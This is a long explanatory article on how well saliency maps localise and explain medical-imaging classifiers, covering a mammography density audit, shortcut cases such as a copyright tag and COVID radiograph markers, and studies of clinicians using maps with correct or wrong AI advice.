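An average score can hide worse maps for some patients, such as those with dense breasts. Their mammograms are the hardest to read because dense tissue looks white, as many cancers do. In November 2026 Jaheen published an audit of 1,345 mammogram views with cancer from 751 patients. Of these views, 632 showed dense breasts and 713 showed less dense ones. Three types of convolutional network (ResNet-50, EfficientNet-B3 and ConvNeXt-T) estimated whether the lesion in each view was malignant. Jaheen trained each type five times on different groups of patients, so that each view was explained using a network that had not been trained on that patient's images. Jaheen then used Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and occlusion to produce maps of the malignancy score.

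Grad-CAM's peak hit 44 per cent of the cancers in dense breasts and 58 per cent in the others. A randomly placed peak would have hit slightly more often in dense breasts, so the chance of a random hit doesn't explain the difference. All three methods did worse in dense breasts on both scores. The table shows each score for dense breasts minus the score for the others.

| Method | Energy lift, bits | After adjustment | Hits per 100 cancers | After adjustment |
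|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | −0.86 | −0.15 | −14.1 | −7.6 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.62 | +0.10 | −10.4 | −3.7 |
| Occlusion | −1.27 | −0.56 | −12.7 | −6.8 |

Grad-CAM's gap of −0.86 bits means that the ratio of saliency on the lesion to saliency elsewhere was 45 per cent lower in dense breasts.

#### The part that lesion type explains

Most of the gap in energy lift between dense and other breasts came from the kind of cancer. Calcifications, which are clusters of tiny calcium specks, appeared in 58.7 per cent of the malignant views of dense breasts and 31.8 per cent of those of other breasts, where solid masses were more common. Calcifications scored 1.81 bits lower than masses, so this difference in frequency alone would produce a gap of about 0.27 × 1.81 = 0.49 bits.

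Jaheen's main adjustment controlled for lesion type, lesion size, breast size and several other features of the case. It removed 81 per cent of the gap in energy lift for Grad-CAM, all of it for Integrated Gradients and 54 per cent for occlusion. Lesion type accounted for 88 per cent of the change. On the pointing game, the adjustment removed only about half of each gap.

Occlusion still had a statistically significant gap of −0.56 bits, but most of it came from EfficientNet, where the gap was −1.19 bits, compared with −0.07 for ResNet-50. This adjustment also assumed that lesion type affects all three methods equally, which the data didn't support. When Jaheen let the effect differ between methods, the gaps were −0.17 to −0.24 bits and none was significant. The evidence that density itself makes maps worse for comparable lesions is therefore weak. Masses show a hint of such an effect, since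 Grad-CAM missed 12 more cancers per 100 in dense breasts, but Jaheen added that analysis after the main one.

Adjusting for lesion type is debatable. Dense tissue can hide (mask) a mass more easily than a cluster of calcium, which may be one reason radiologists found relatively more calcifications in dense breasts. If so, the adjustment removes part of the effect it is meant to isolate. When Jaheen adjusted only for breast size, view and a marker of the scanner or site, none of which can result from masking, Grad-CAM's gap was still −0.51 bits. Whatever the cause, patients with dense breasts get worse maps, and only the unadjusted gap measures that difference.

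#### The image, the network or the method

To find out how much of the gap came from the images, Jaheen made a map that uses no network. It subtracts a heavily blurred copy of the mammogram from a slightly blurred one, which leaves small spots that stand out from their surroundings. This map scored 0.44 bits lower in dense breasts, so the lesions there are less conspicuous. The unadjusted gaps for the saliency methods were 0.18 to 0.83 bits larger, but only occlusion's excess remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

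Grad-CAM maps on all three types and Integrated Gradients maps on ResNet-50 showed no density gap when the networks had random weights. The gap in those maps therefore depends on what the networks learned.

Jaheen also tested whether the networks used the lesions by filling in each lesion from the surrounding tissue, measuring how far the malignancy score dropped, and subtracting the average drop for regions of the same shape elsewhere in the breast. The networks relied less on the lesion in dense breasts, both before and after adjustment. They were also less accurate there, with an area under the curve of 0.755 against 0.820. A map that puts less saliency on a lesion in a dense breast may therefore accurately reflect how the network works. In a removal test, the pixels with the highest saliency mattered more than those with the lowest in 94 to 99 per cent of views.

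All the images are digitised film from one collection, and radiologists graded the density by eye. Every image contains a lesion that a radiologist had found, so the images include no cancers completely hidden by dense tissue. The audit can't show how the maps would behave in screening, where most women have no lesion and some cancers are invisible.

### How often mammography studies test location

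Few studies of AI for mammography go this far. Pesapane, Rotili and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography*, reviewed research up to January 2026 and found 14 eligible studies of saliency maps and other kinds of explanation. Five judged only by eye that the explanations were plausible. Seven measured some property of the explanations on their own data, and two also tested them on outside data. None tested whether the explanations helped radiologists.

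Only two of the 14 studies used the pointing game. One reported scores of 0.41 for Grad-CAM, 0.35 for Eigen-CAM and 0.30 for Grad-CAM++, and these hardly changed when the researchers counted only cancers that the network had detected. The other reported 0.56 and 0.64 for its own two kinds of map. The two studies' scores aren't directly comparable with each other or with Jaheen's, because the data, annotations and tolerances differ.

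### Agreement with an expert is not faithfulness

An outline shows where the disease is, but a network may base its prediction on something else. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues point out that a faithful map then gets a poor localisation score, as may have happened with the gliomas in their brain scans. In mammography, the right standard can also depend on how far ahead the network predicts. Pesapane and colleagues describe a network that predicts future breast cancer. Its maps concentrated on small areas when the cancer was up to about a year away, much as a cancer detector's would, but reflected general features of the breast when it was more than three years away. A lesion outline would be the wrong standard for the longer-range predictions, because the lesion may not exist yet.

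A map can also make the opposite error, which is harder to notice, by falling on a lesion that the network ignores. This is especially likely if the method favours conspicuous structures or the usual site of the disease. Qiu built a map without using the classifier, by marking the parts of a radiograph that looked unusual compared with the same positions in 1,000 other radiographs. Its average accuracy was 50 per cent, between CAM's 48 and Grad-CAM's 53, even though it could not show how the classifier reached its answer.

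Multiplying this map by the CAM map raised accuracy to 60 per cent. Qiu then correlated the maps with the results of an occlusion test. The combined map had a correlation of 0.15, against 0.22 for CAM and 0.20 for Grad-CAM, so the map that best matched the radiologists' judgement was the least faithful to the network. Its gain in accuracy is less certain than its loss of faithfulness, because the gain disappeared when Qiu drew the boxes by a different rule. Similarly, XRAI localised disease best in Arun and colleagues' tests, but its maps changed too little when they randomised all the network's weights.

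A highlight in a sensible place also does not mean that the prediction is right. Doctors have no reference outline for a new patient, so Chapagai and colleagues instead measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest. They divided the chest's share of the saliency by its share of the image, which gives 1 for a uniform map. For the DenseNet-121, the typical value was between 1.55 and 1.67 at every hospital, for both false alarms and correct findings. At the two American hospitals, the measure was no better than chance at distinguishing false alarms from correct findings. On the Vietnamese radiographs, it helped somewhat to distinguish them, but less than the network's confidence did.

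Adding the measure to an error detector based on confidence never improved the detector's area under the curve by more than 0.011. On the Vietnamese radiographs, it made the DenseNet-121's detector worse. At the training hospital, errors were slightly more common when maps concentrated more on the chest, and in Vietnam the relationship was reversed. Chapagai and colleagues attribute much of the reversal to a different mix of findings. They tested only this one coarse summary of a map, but a confident false alarm also comes from something in the image that resembles disease, usually in the chest too.

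## Using maps to find a network that relies on the wrong evidence

Saliency maps can help expose a fault that recurs across a dataset, though they are poor at catching a single wrong prediction. A common fault is relying on a shortcut, a cue that goes with the label in the training data but isn't the evidence the network should use. Accuracy alone often doesn't reveal a shortcut, because test images from the same source usually contain it too. Someone who knows the subject may recognise that a highlighted cue has nothing to do with the answer, and can then test whether the prediction depends on it.

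### A horse classifier that read a copyright tag

In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared a convolutional network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of model that summarises small patches of an image and passes the summary to a linear classifier. They tested both on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs in 20 categories. The two did almost equally well on horses, with an average precision of 81.6 per cent for the network and 80.5 per cent for the older model.

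The network's LRP maps marked the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's maps marked the lower left corner, which contained a photographer's copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and researchers had used the benchmark for years without noticing the tags.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then erased the tag from a picture of a horse. The Fisher vector classifier no longer classified the picture as a horse, but the network's prediction hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labelled it a horse. These edits are stronger evidence than the maps because they show that the tag could determine the classifier's prediction whether or not the picture contained a horse.

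### Sorting hundreds of maps

The convolutional network also used a shortcut to recognise aeroplanes. It accepted only square images, so Lapuschkin and colleagues had padded the shorter side of each photograph by repeating its border pixels. In aeroplane photographs this usually produced an even strip of blue sky, which the network had learned to use as evidence. They missed this when they inspected maps for all 20 categories by eye, and found it only when they sorted the maps by computer. They then confirmed that changing the type of padding strongly affected the network's output.

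Their sorting method, spectral relevance analysis, shrinks each map to a grid such as 20 by 20, links it to the maps most similar to it, and looks for groups of linked maps. To estimate the number of groups, it uses the matrix

L = D − W,

where W has a 1 for each linked pair of maps and D lists each map's number of links along its diagonal. Suppose there are four maps, with the first linked only to the second and the third only to the fourth:

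L = [[1, −1, 0, 0], [−1, 1, 0, 0], [0, 0, 1, −1], [0, 0, −1, 1]]

The eigenvalues of this matrix are 0, 0, 2 and 2, and the number of zeros equals the number of separate groups. Groups in real data usually have a few links between them, so the user looks for several eigenvalues close to zero followed by a jump to larger values.

The method found four groups among the Fisher vector classifier's horse maps. One marked the horse and rider, and another marked hurdles and other features of riding events. The remaining two marked the copyright tag, one in upright photographs and the other in wide ones. The tag probably formed two groups because the method compares maps position by position. A cue that appears in a different place in every image would be harder for the method to find.

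A person still has to look at each group and decide whether its highlight makes sense. *Software for dataset-wide XAI* recreates the horse analysis with three programs, Zennit, CoRelAy and ViRelAy, which let the user browse the groups. It recommends looking at several groupings, since the most informative one depends on the problem.

### COVID-19 networks that used marks outside the lungs

Early in the pandemic, several teams reported networks that accurately detected COVID-19 in chest radiographs. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained a DenseNet-121 on similar data. The 408 radiographs in the COVID-19 collection came from scientific publications and websites, while the radiographs without COVID-19 came from a collection of 112,120 at a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources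 therefore predicted the label, even if it was unrelated to the disease. On radiographs from Spain, the network lost half its predictive performance.

DeGrave and colleagues used Expected Gradients to look for the reason, with COVID-negative training images as baselines. Some maps highlighted the lungs, while others highlighted the letters that label the patient's left or right side, arrows, the image edges, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. In one COVID-19 patient's radiograph, the strongest highlights were in the bottom corners, outside the lungs. The style of the letters differed between the two sources, and the shoulders tended to be higher in the frame in the COVID-19 images.

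They tested the letters by swapping them between a positive and a negative radiograph. The log odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63 for the positive image, making the odds about 280 times lower, and rose by 13.85 for the negative one, making them about a million times higher. For comparison, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive prediction as much as the letters did, and only four raised the negative one as much. Moving the shoulders of a negative image to its top corners raised the log odds by 6.57, more than all but four of 1,000 random patches did.

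The random patches are a needed comparison because any clumsy edit might change the prediction. The edits show that letters and shoulder position can strongly affect the network, but a few edited images can't show how much of its overall accuracy depends on them. The drop on the Spanish radiographs is better evidence of the scale of the problem. Even that test can miss shortcuts, because some also work at new hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could still recognise a patient's sex, and the direction in which the X-rays passed through the body, on radiographs from elsewhere.

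### Doctors, nurses and a biased image search

In the Grad-CAM paper, Selvaraju and colleagues used maps to find a bias and then changed the training data. They trained a VGG-16 to distinguish doctors from nurses on the top 250 image-search results for each. The network did well on other images from the search engine but reached only 82 per cent accuracy on its final test. Grad-CAM marked people's faces and hairstyles, and the network misclassified several female doctors as nurses and several male nurses as doctors.

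This happened because men appeared in 78 per cent of the doctor images from the search, and women in 93 per cent of the nurse images. Selvaraju and colleagues added female doctors and male nurses while keeping the number of images per class the same, and the retrained network reached 90 per cent accuracy on a more balanced test set.

This is good evidence that the balance of the data mattered, but it is less clear that the maps were needed, because a count of the errors by gender would have raised the same suspicion. The maps did help connect the errors to something visible in the images, so the developers knew what to change.

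### A planted marker that Grad-CAM missed

A shortcut can be obvious in one kind of map and nearly invisible in another. *When Explanations Lie*, a tutorial for students of medical imaging, demonstrates this with children's chest radiographs. It adds a bright square to the top left corner of every pneumonia image and the bottom right corner of every normal one, then trains a small convolutional network on them. The network classified 100 per cent of the test images correctly when they had the squares, but only 67 per cent without them. About 63 per cent of the test images showed pneumonia, so always answering "pneumonia" would have done almost as well as the network did without the squares.

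For one marked pneumonia image, the tutorial measured the share of each map that fell on the square, which covered 1.6 per cent of the image:

| Method | Share of the map on the square, per cent |
|---|---|
| Occlusion | 100 |
| Integrated Gradients | 57 |
| SmoothGrad | 27 |
| Plain gradient | 26 |
| Grad-CAM | 2 |

Grad-CAM put barely more saliency on the square than a uniform map would. Yet when the tutorial covered both corners with grey, the predicted probability of pneumonia fell from almost 100 per cent to 40 per cent. The tutorial attributes Grad-CAM's miss to its coarse grid. One image is not enough to rank the methods, but it shows why a developer looking for small marks should not rely on Grad-CAM alone.

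### Testing maps on networks with known faults

Successful cases don't show how often maps fail to expose a fault, so Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) deliberately built faults into networks in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*. To create a shortcut, they placed every bird in a training set against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The resulting network distinguished empty skies from empty bamboo forests with 97 per cent accuracy, which showed that it had learned the backgrounds.

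Fifteen explanation methods produced maps of these images, and most of the maps gave substantial weight to the background. Their similarity to a reference map ranged from 0.78 to 0.98 on SSIM, where 1 is a perfect match. These scores somewhat overstate the methods' success, because the reference was weighted by each method's own map of the bare background. Against a plain outline of the background, most methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70. VarGrad, which scored best against the weighted reference, scored only 0.08 against the plain outline.

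Maps were much less useful for finding wrong training labels. Adebayo and colleagues swapped the labels of 10 per cent of the training images and compared the maps for those images with maps from a network trained on the correct labels. The similarity between the two sets of maps was 0.73 to 0.99, so a developer could hardly have picked out the mislabelled images from their maps.

Maps also did little to reveal when images were unlike the training data. For pictures of clothing, the plain gradient maps from a network trained on handwritten digits had a similarity of 0.70 to those from a network trained on clothing. The pixel rankings in the two sets of maps had a correlation of about zero, but a viewer sees the overall shape rather than the ranking.

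Adebayo and colleagues then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. Participants saw photographs of dogs with the network's predictions and maps, and rated whether they would recommend the network for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

| Network | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
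|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

With plain gradients and SmoothGrad, people rated the network with the shortcut two points lower than the sound one. With Integrated Gradients, they rated both the same. Most participants noticed that the shortcut network's maps did not highlight what they expected, but some recommended it anyway. Participants more firmly rejected the network trained with wrong labels, mainly because they could see that its predictions were wrong. This may partly reflect the task, since people who know dogs can check the breed themselves.

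### When the user doesn't suspect the shortcut

The participants in that study could see the background in every image. A shortcut is harder to find when the user doesn't suspect it and the images they inspect may not contain it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using hand and knee radiographs and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to all the training images of one class.

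To confirm that each network had learned its shortcut, they added the cue to images that the network had assigned to other classes. They counted the network as relying on the cue if more than 85 per cent of these images then switched to the class that went with it. A normal network had to change its prediction on fewer than 10 per cent of images for each of the three cues.

When the image contained a tag, the maps usually marked it, but they also marked it for normal networks that ignored the tag. The table gives the similarity between each method's map and an ideal map that marks only the tag.

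| Method | Hands: relies on tag | Hands: ignores tag | Dogs: relies on tag | Dogs: ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

For the dogs, the plain gradient map matched the tag slightly better when the network ignored the tag. A highlight on a tag is therefore a reason to test whether the network uses the tag, but it doesn't establish that it does.

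A map cannot mark a tag that is not in the image. Adebayo and colleagues compared maps of untagged images from the normal and the shortcut networks, and concluded that the maps would not alert a user to the fault. For the hand radiographs, the similarity between the normal and shortcut maps was 0.75 for guided backpropagation but only 0.35 to 0.39 for the other three methods, so the maps often did differ. That difference would not have helped much, because noisy maps differ between any two networks and a developer usually has no sound network for comparison. For the blurred background, all the methods performed poorly even when the blur was present and the tester knew about it.

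The study also included 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. They rated a dog-breed classifier on the same five-point scale, and only some of them had been told about possible shortcuts. Apart from SmoothGrad, the explanations were a ranking of the most influential training images and TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user has defined, such as "tag". A control group saw only the predictions. These are the median ratings for the network with the shortcut:

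| Explanation | Not told about shortcuts | Told about shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |

The explanations made people somewhat more cautious, but a rating of 3 is only the middle of the scale. The only people who rejected the network were those who knew about possible shortcuts and saw TCAV results. TCAV has an advantage because it tests a named concept directly, but someone has to think of the concept first.

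The negative conclusion may be too broad. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal shortcuts the user doesn't know about, and proposes a way to compare types of explanation on this task. The aeroplane case also shows that searching many maps can reveal something nobody suspected. The participants saw individual explanations rather than a sorted collection, so their results are weak evidence about that kind of search.

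### Where the evidence is and what it is

Even an accurate highlight doesn't show which property of the region the network used. In the doctor and nurse example, a highlight on the head could mean that the network relied on hair length, a hat or the shape of the face.

Some shortcuts have no specific location in the image. Suppose one hospital's scanner makes brighter pictures and that hospital treats more patients with pneumonia, so a chest network learns a score equal to 20 times the image's average brightness. Raising every pixel by 0.1 raises the score by 2. But the gradient for each of the 50,176 pixels is 20 / 50,176, or about 0.0004, so the plain gradient map has the same value everywhere. Gradient times input is worse, because multiplying the pixel values by equal gradients only produces a scaled copy of the radiograph. The bright ribs and spine would stand out, and a viewer might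 conclude that the network relied on bones.

This kind of shortcut occurs in real data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that sharpness and contrast both differ between the positive and negative images in COVIDx, an early public collection of COVID-19 radiographs, but not in three collections that medical professionals put together. Its method uses "detective" networks instead of saliency maps, each trained to detect one kind of shortcut. If a detective separates positive from negative images better than chance, the shortcut exists in the data. A developer would still need to test whether a particular network uses it.

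DeGrave and colleagues trained a pair of networks to make COVID-negative radiographs look positive, and the reverse. The networks changed the opacity of the lungs, which fits real signs of the disease, but they also changed the letters and borders in the images. Viewers could see the change itself instead of a patch of colour marking where it was. However, these networks learned the differences between the two datasets, and the classifier may not use all of them.

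Concept relevance propagation, the method behind the bird heat maps described earlier, tries to answer "what" from inside the classifier. It extends LRP by following the score back through one chosen feature map at a time. The earlier two-pixel network, S = 3h₁ + 5h₂, shows how this works. With x₁ = 0.3 and x₂ = 0.5, h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) is 0.1 and h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁) is 0.2, so they contribute 0.3 and 1.0 to the score of 1.3. LRP's basic rule gives these values for the pixels:

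| Route | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Through h₁ only | 1.8 | −1.5 |
| Through h₂ only | −1.5 | 2.5 |
| Ordinary map | 0.3 | 1.0 |

The separate maps show that the two internal values compare the pixels in opposite directions. In the ordinary map, both pixels simply appear to support the class.

In a real network, the user also sees example images in which the chosen feature map contributed strongly. If the examples all contain striped feathers, the user can label the highlight "stripes" instead of "wing". The label is a person's guess, and one feature map may respond to several unrelated patterns. The method gives the user a more specific hypothesis than an ordinary heat map does, but the user still has to test it.

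### From a suspicious highlight to a test

The successful cases suggest a procedure for the chest network:

1. Make maps for several hundred radiographs per finding, including correct predictions, since a shortcut often gives the right answer. Use a pixel-level method as well as Grad-CAM, so that small marks don't disappear in the coarse grid.
2. Shrink the maps and cluster them separately for each finding. Ask a radiologist to look at examples from every cluster, including the small ones.
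3. Turn any odd highlight into a specific claim, such as "a chest drain raises the pneumothorax score even when there is no pneumothorax".
4. Edit the images in both directions. Remove the drain from radiographs that have one, and add it to radiographs that don't. Make edits of the same size at random places for comparison.
5. Measure the change in score and the share of predictions that switch, over many images.

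If the developer adds a drain to 200 radiographs that the network had classified as free of pneumothorax, and the prediction changes for 150 of them but for only 6 after random edits, the network clearly responds to drains. If the drain changes no more predictions than the random edits do, the map may have been misleading, or the network may have enough other evidence in those images to keep its prediction.

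The developer should also change the brightness, contrast, sharpness and padding of whole images, even if no map looks suspicious, because a map may not show that the network relies on these properties. If any edit reveals a shortcut, the developer can collect training images in which the cue is no longer correlated with the label, retrain the network and repeat the edits.

The same approach can test a possible sign of disease. Sundararajan and colleagues' maps of retinal photographs suggested that their network recognised lesions by their edges. A developer could check this by blurring the edges, while keeping each lesion's size and average colour, and comparing the change in score with the change from blurring healthy tissue nearby. If the edges matter, eye specialists can examine whether the edges also help to identify the disease in photographs from other hospitals.

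## What maps change in specialists' decisions

A developer who sees a suspicious highlight can edit the image and run the network again. A doctor usually has to decide whether to follow the network's answer with only the scan, the answer and perhaps a map. Researchers have measured three outcomes: whether doctors like the map, whether it improves their decisions when the AI is right, and whether it helps them notice when the AI is wrong. Each needs its own test, because doctors can like a map that has no effect on their diagnoses.

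### Good ratings, few tests of safety

In May 2026, Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies involving 861 clinicians. The table shows the results of the studies that measured each outcome directly, for example with a rating scale or a diagnostic test.

| Outcome | Studies | Favourable | Mixed | No effect | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
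| Clinical usefulness | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Safety | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Safety here mainly means whether an explanation keeps clinicians from accepting wrong answers. Only six studies tested this directly, and the two favourable results came from procedures designed to make doctors weigh alternatives, not from the usual display of a map. The table covers explanations of every kind, although 37 of the 51 studies used saliency maps or related methods.

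The 23 favourable results for diagnostic decisions probably overstate how much explanations help. In one of these studies, most of the rise in neurosurgeons' accuracy came from the AI's answer, before they had seen a map. To isolate the effect of a map, researchers have to compare decisions made with the answer and the map against decisions made with the answer alone.

Most of the studies were also small. The median number of clinicians was 10. In 21 studies, the researchers only collected opinions or had a few experts look over the maps. Ud Din and colleagues rated any study with fewer than 10 clinicians at high risk of bias, and required at least 20 for a low rating. They report 31 studies at high risk, 13 at moderate risk and 8 at low risk, a total of 52, although they included only 51.

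The review leaves out a randomised trial with 457 clinicians, almost four times as many as in the largest study it covers. The trial, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), tested accurate and deliberately biased models, with and without maps.

### Whether doctors like the map

Surveys tend to be favourable. In one that Ud Din and colleagues describe, 97 clinicians rated Grad-CAM highly for understandability and trust. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* asked ten radiologists from eight British institutions to stage lung cancers with a simulated AI. They were more willing to adopt the system when it came with any of three kinds of explanation, one of which was a map-like display of important features. They also found the explanations useful for confirming or challenging the AI's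 answer. However, these opinions don't establish that the radiologists would have challenged the answers that were wrong.

Other specialists were less enthusiastic. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, Sümer, Huber and colleagues (2025) asked medical geneticists to rate an AI's help in recognising genetic syndromes from photographs of faces. On a scale from −2 to 2, those who were given maps rated the AI's predictions 0.54 on average and the maps −0.44. More than a third of the map ratings were the lowest possible. Ud Din and colleagues summarise this study as reporting high satisfaction, which doesn't match the ratings.

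Ten radiologists who used several kinds of map to look for prostate lesions also rated them poorly, mainly because the maps marked the wrong places. In *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, Jin, Fatehi and colleagues asked their 35 neurosurgeons before each map whether they wanted to see it. Twenty-three said yes for fewer than 30 per cent of the scans, including five who never did, and three wanted every map. The neurosurgeons were more likely to want a map when they disagreed with the AI.

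Doctors' ratings are a poor substitute for testing what they understand or do. In a study of 27 ophthalmologists, which Ud Din and colleagues rate at low risk of bias, the doctors often understood the AI's output less well than they thought. Among the geneticists, higher ratings for a map correlated only weakly (0.15) with greater improvement in diagnosis.

### When the AI is right

Jin and colleagues asked 12 attending neurosurgeons, two fellows and 21 residents across Canada to distinguish glioblastoma, the most aggressive grade of glioma, from lower grades on 25 MRI scans. The AI, a three-dimensional convolutional network, classified 22 of the scans correctly. The maps came from SmoothGrad, which had done best of 16 methods in computer tests of how accurately each reflected the network's decisions.

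The doctors graded each scan on their own, then could change their grade after seeing the AI's answer and again after seeing the map. Their average accuracy was 82.5 per cent alone, 87.7 per cent with the answer and 88.5 per cent with the map as well. The gain from the answer was statistically significant (p = 0.002), but the further gain from the map was not (p = 0.35). With both, the doctors did not do significantly better than the AI alone (88 per cent).

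The maps changed few decisions. Out of 759 decisions, the doctors changed 44 after seeing the AI's answer, always to agree with it, and 13 after seeing the map. Nine of those 13 changes were correct. The order of the steps may have reduced the map's effect, because the doctors had committed to an answer twice before seeing it. A map shown together with the AI's answer might influence them more.

Jabbour and colleagues avoided this problem by showing maps to only some of the clinicians. The participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. These clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest radiograph. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

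Jabbour and colleagues randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see AI predictions with maps and 231 to see the predictions alone. Each clinician first assessed two patients without AI, and their baseline accuracy was 73.0 per cent. They then assessed six patients with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a biased one.

With the standard model, accuracy rose by 2.9 percentage points without maps (95 per cent confidence interval 0.5 to 5.2) and by 4.4 points with them (2.0 to 6.9). The maps therefore account for at most 1.5 points of the increase, and the intervals overlap so much that this difference could easily be due to chance.

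#### A map that pointed to a diagnostic sign

Sümer and colleagues showed geneticists 18 photographs of children who had one of five genetic syndromes or none. The geneticists diagnosed each face unaided and then again with predictions from a ResNet-50. Eighteen geneticists saw only the predicted probabilities, while 13 also saw a DeepLIFT saliency map and scores for the importance of the eyes, nose and mouth.

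In one photograph, the network correctly recognised Noonan syndrome. The map highlighted the eyes, which often slant downwards at the outer corners in this syndrome. An expert on the research team said the map helped to emphasise this classic sign. On this image, the geneticists with maps improved more than those without and were also more confident. The map plausibly helped because it directed attention to a feature that geneticists already know how to interpret.

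Sümer and colleagues chose this photograph because the two groups differed strongly on it, so it was not typical of the whole set. Across all the photographs that the network classified correctly, accuracy rose by 14.6 percentage points with maps and by 19.0 points without them, a difference that was not significant. With only 31 participants, the study could have missed a modest effect in either direction.

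#### Results from other specialties and live use

Some smaller studies report better results. In *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*, four radiologists judged whether 200 suspicious breast findings were benign or malignant. Ud Din and colleagues report that accuracy improved with the explanations, but they rate the study at high risk of bias. They also cite a three-centre study in which an AI with Grad-CAM significantly improved the grading of narrowed neck arteries. Their summary doesn't separate the effect of the maps from that of the AI.

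Other studies found no benefit or some harm. In one, 16 orthopaedists were no more accurate when an AI's predictions came with coloured maps. In a breast cancer study with 28 clinicians, Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2025) added maps of the tumour's location to the AI's confidence score, and then more detail. Ud Din and colleagues report that accuracy fell compared with the simplest display and that the clinicians found the output harder to understand.

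Carlile, Hurt and colleagues (2020), in *Deployment of artificial intelligence for radiographic diagnosis of COVID-19 pneumonia*, studied a tool in routine use in an emergency department, rather than in an experiment where participants know that someone is studying how they respond to the AI. According to Ud Din and colleagues, 45 physicians saw predictions with Grad-CAM maps and did not change their diagnoses, although the model was highly accurate.

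The display may not have been a standard Grad-CAM map, because the algorithm had learned from 22,000 annotations by radiologists and coloured the radiograph by the probability of pneumonia. The result also covers the whole tool, so it can't isolate the map's effect. In ACEP Now's *Artificial Intelligence Tool Could Help Triage COVID-19 Patients in the Emergency Department*, co-author Albert Hsiao recalled that emergency doctors had found his team's algorithm useful in a quarter of their patients. If he meant the same deployment, the two accounts are compatible, because doctors may value a tool that confirms what they already think.

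### When the AI is wrong

Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, tested how readily specialists follow wrong advice by asking 92 radiologists to read mammograms from 15 patients. The radiologists scored each breast on BI-RADS, a standard scale of suspicion, which gave 2,760 decisions. They believed that a real AI was advising them, but the researchers had written the 30 suggestions themselves and made 8 of them wrong, six by one point and two by two points.

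The radiologists gave the right score 78 per cent of the time when the AI's suggestion was correct, but only 28 per cent of the time when it was wrong. Their errors tended to match the size and direction of the errors in the suggestions. No group read the same mammograms without AI, so some of the gap may be due to harder cases. Even so, the match between the errors is good evidence that the suggestions influenced the radiologists.

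One group saw only the suggestions, another could also open a heat map, and a third could open both the map and a chart of case attributes, such as the shape and margin of a mass. The three groups' errors did not differed significantly. This comparison used only some of the 2,760 decisions. The rest came from a second experiment, on attitudes to AI, in which everyone could open the maps.

The radiologists opened the maps in 83 per cent of the cases where they were available, most often before looking at the AI's suggestion. The maps couldn't expose a network's faulty reasoning, though, because a senior radiologist had drawn them by hand to mark the tissue most likely to look abnormal. They might also be of little use against an error of one point, where the radiologist has found the right place but has to decide how suspicious it is.

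#### Accurate and wrong advice compared

Three of the trials used maps computed from real networks and measured accuracy without AI, with the AI's answer alone, and with the AI's answer and a map. The table shows the change from unaided accuracy in percentage points.

| Clinicians and type of advice | Answer only | Answer and map |
|---|---|---|
| Neurosurgeons, correct answer | +5.4 | +6.0 |
| Neurosurgeons, wrong answer | −9.0 | −7.9 |
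| Geneticists, correct answer | +19.0 | +14.6 |
| Geneticists, wrong answer | −21.3 | −20.5 |
| Hospital clinicians, standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Hospital clinicians, biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

In all three trials, wrong or biased advice did almost as much harm with a map as without one. When the AI was wrong, the neurosurgeons were right in 50 of 89 decisions on their own, 42 after seeing its answer and 43 after seeing the map, as calculated from Jin and colleagues' counts of individual decisions. These decisions concern only three scans, so they are weak evidence by themselves.

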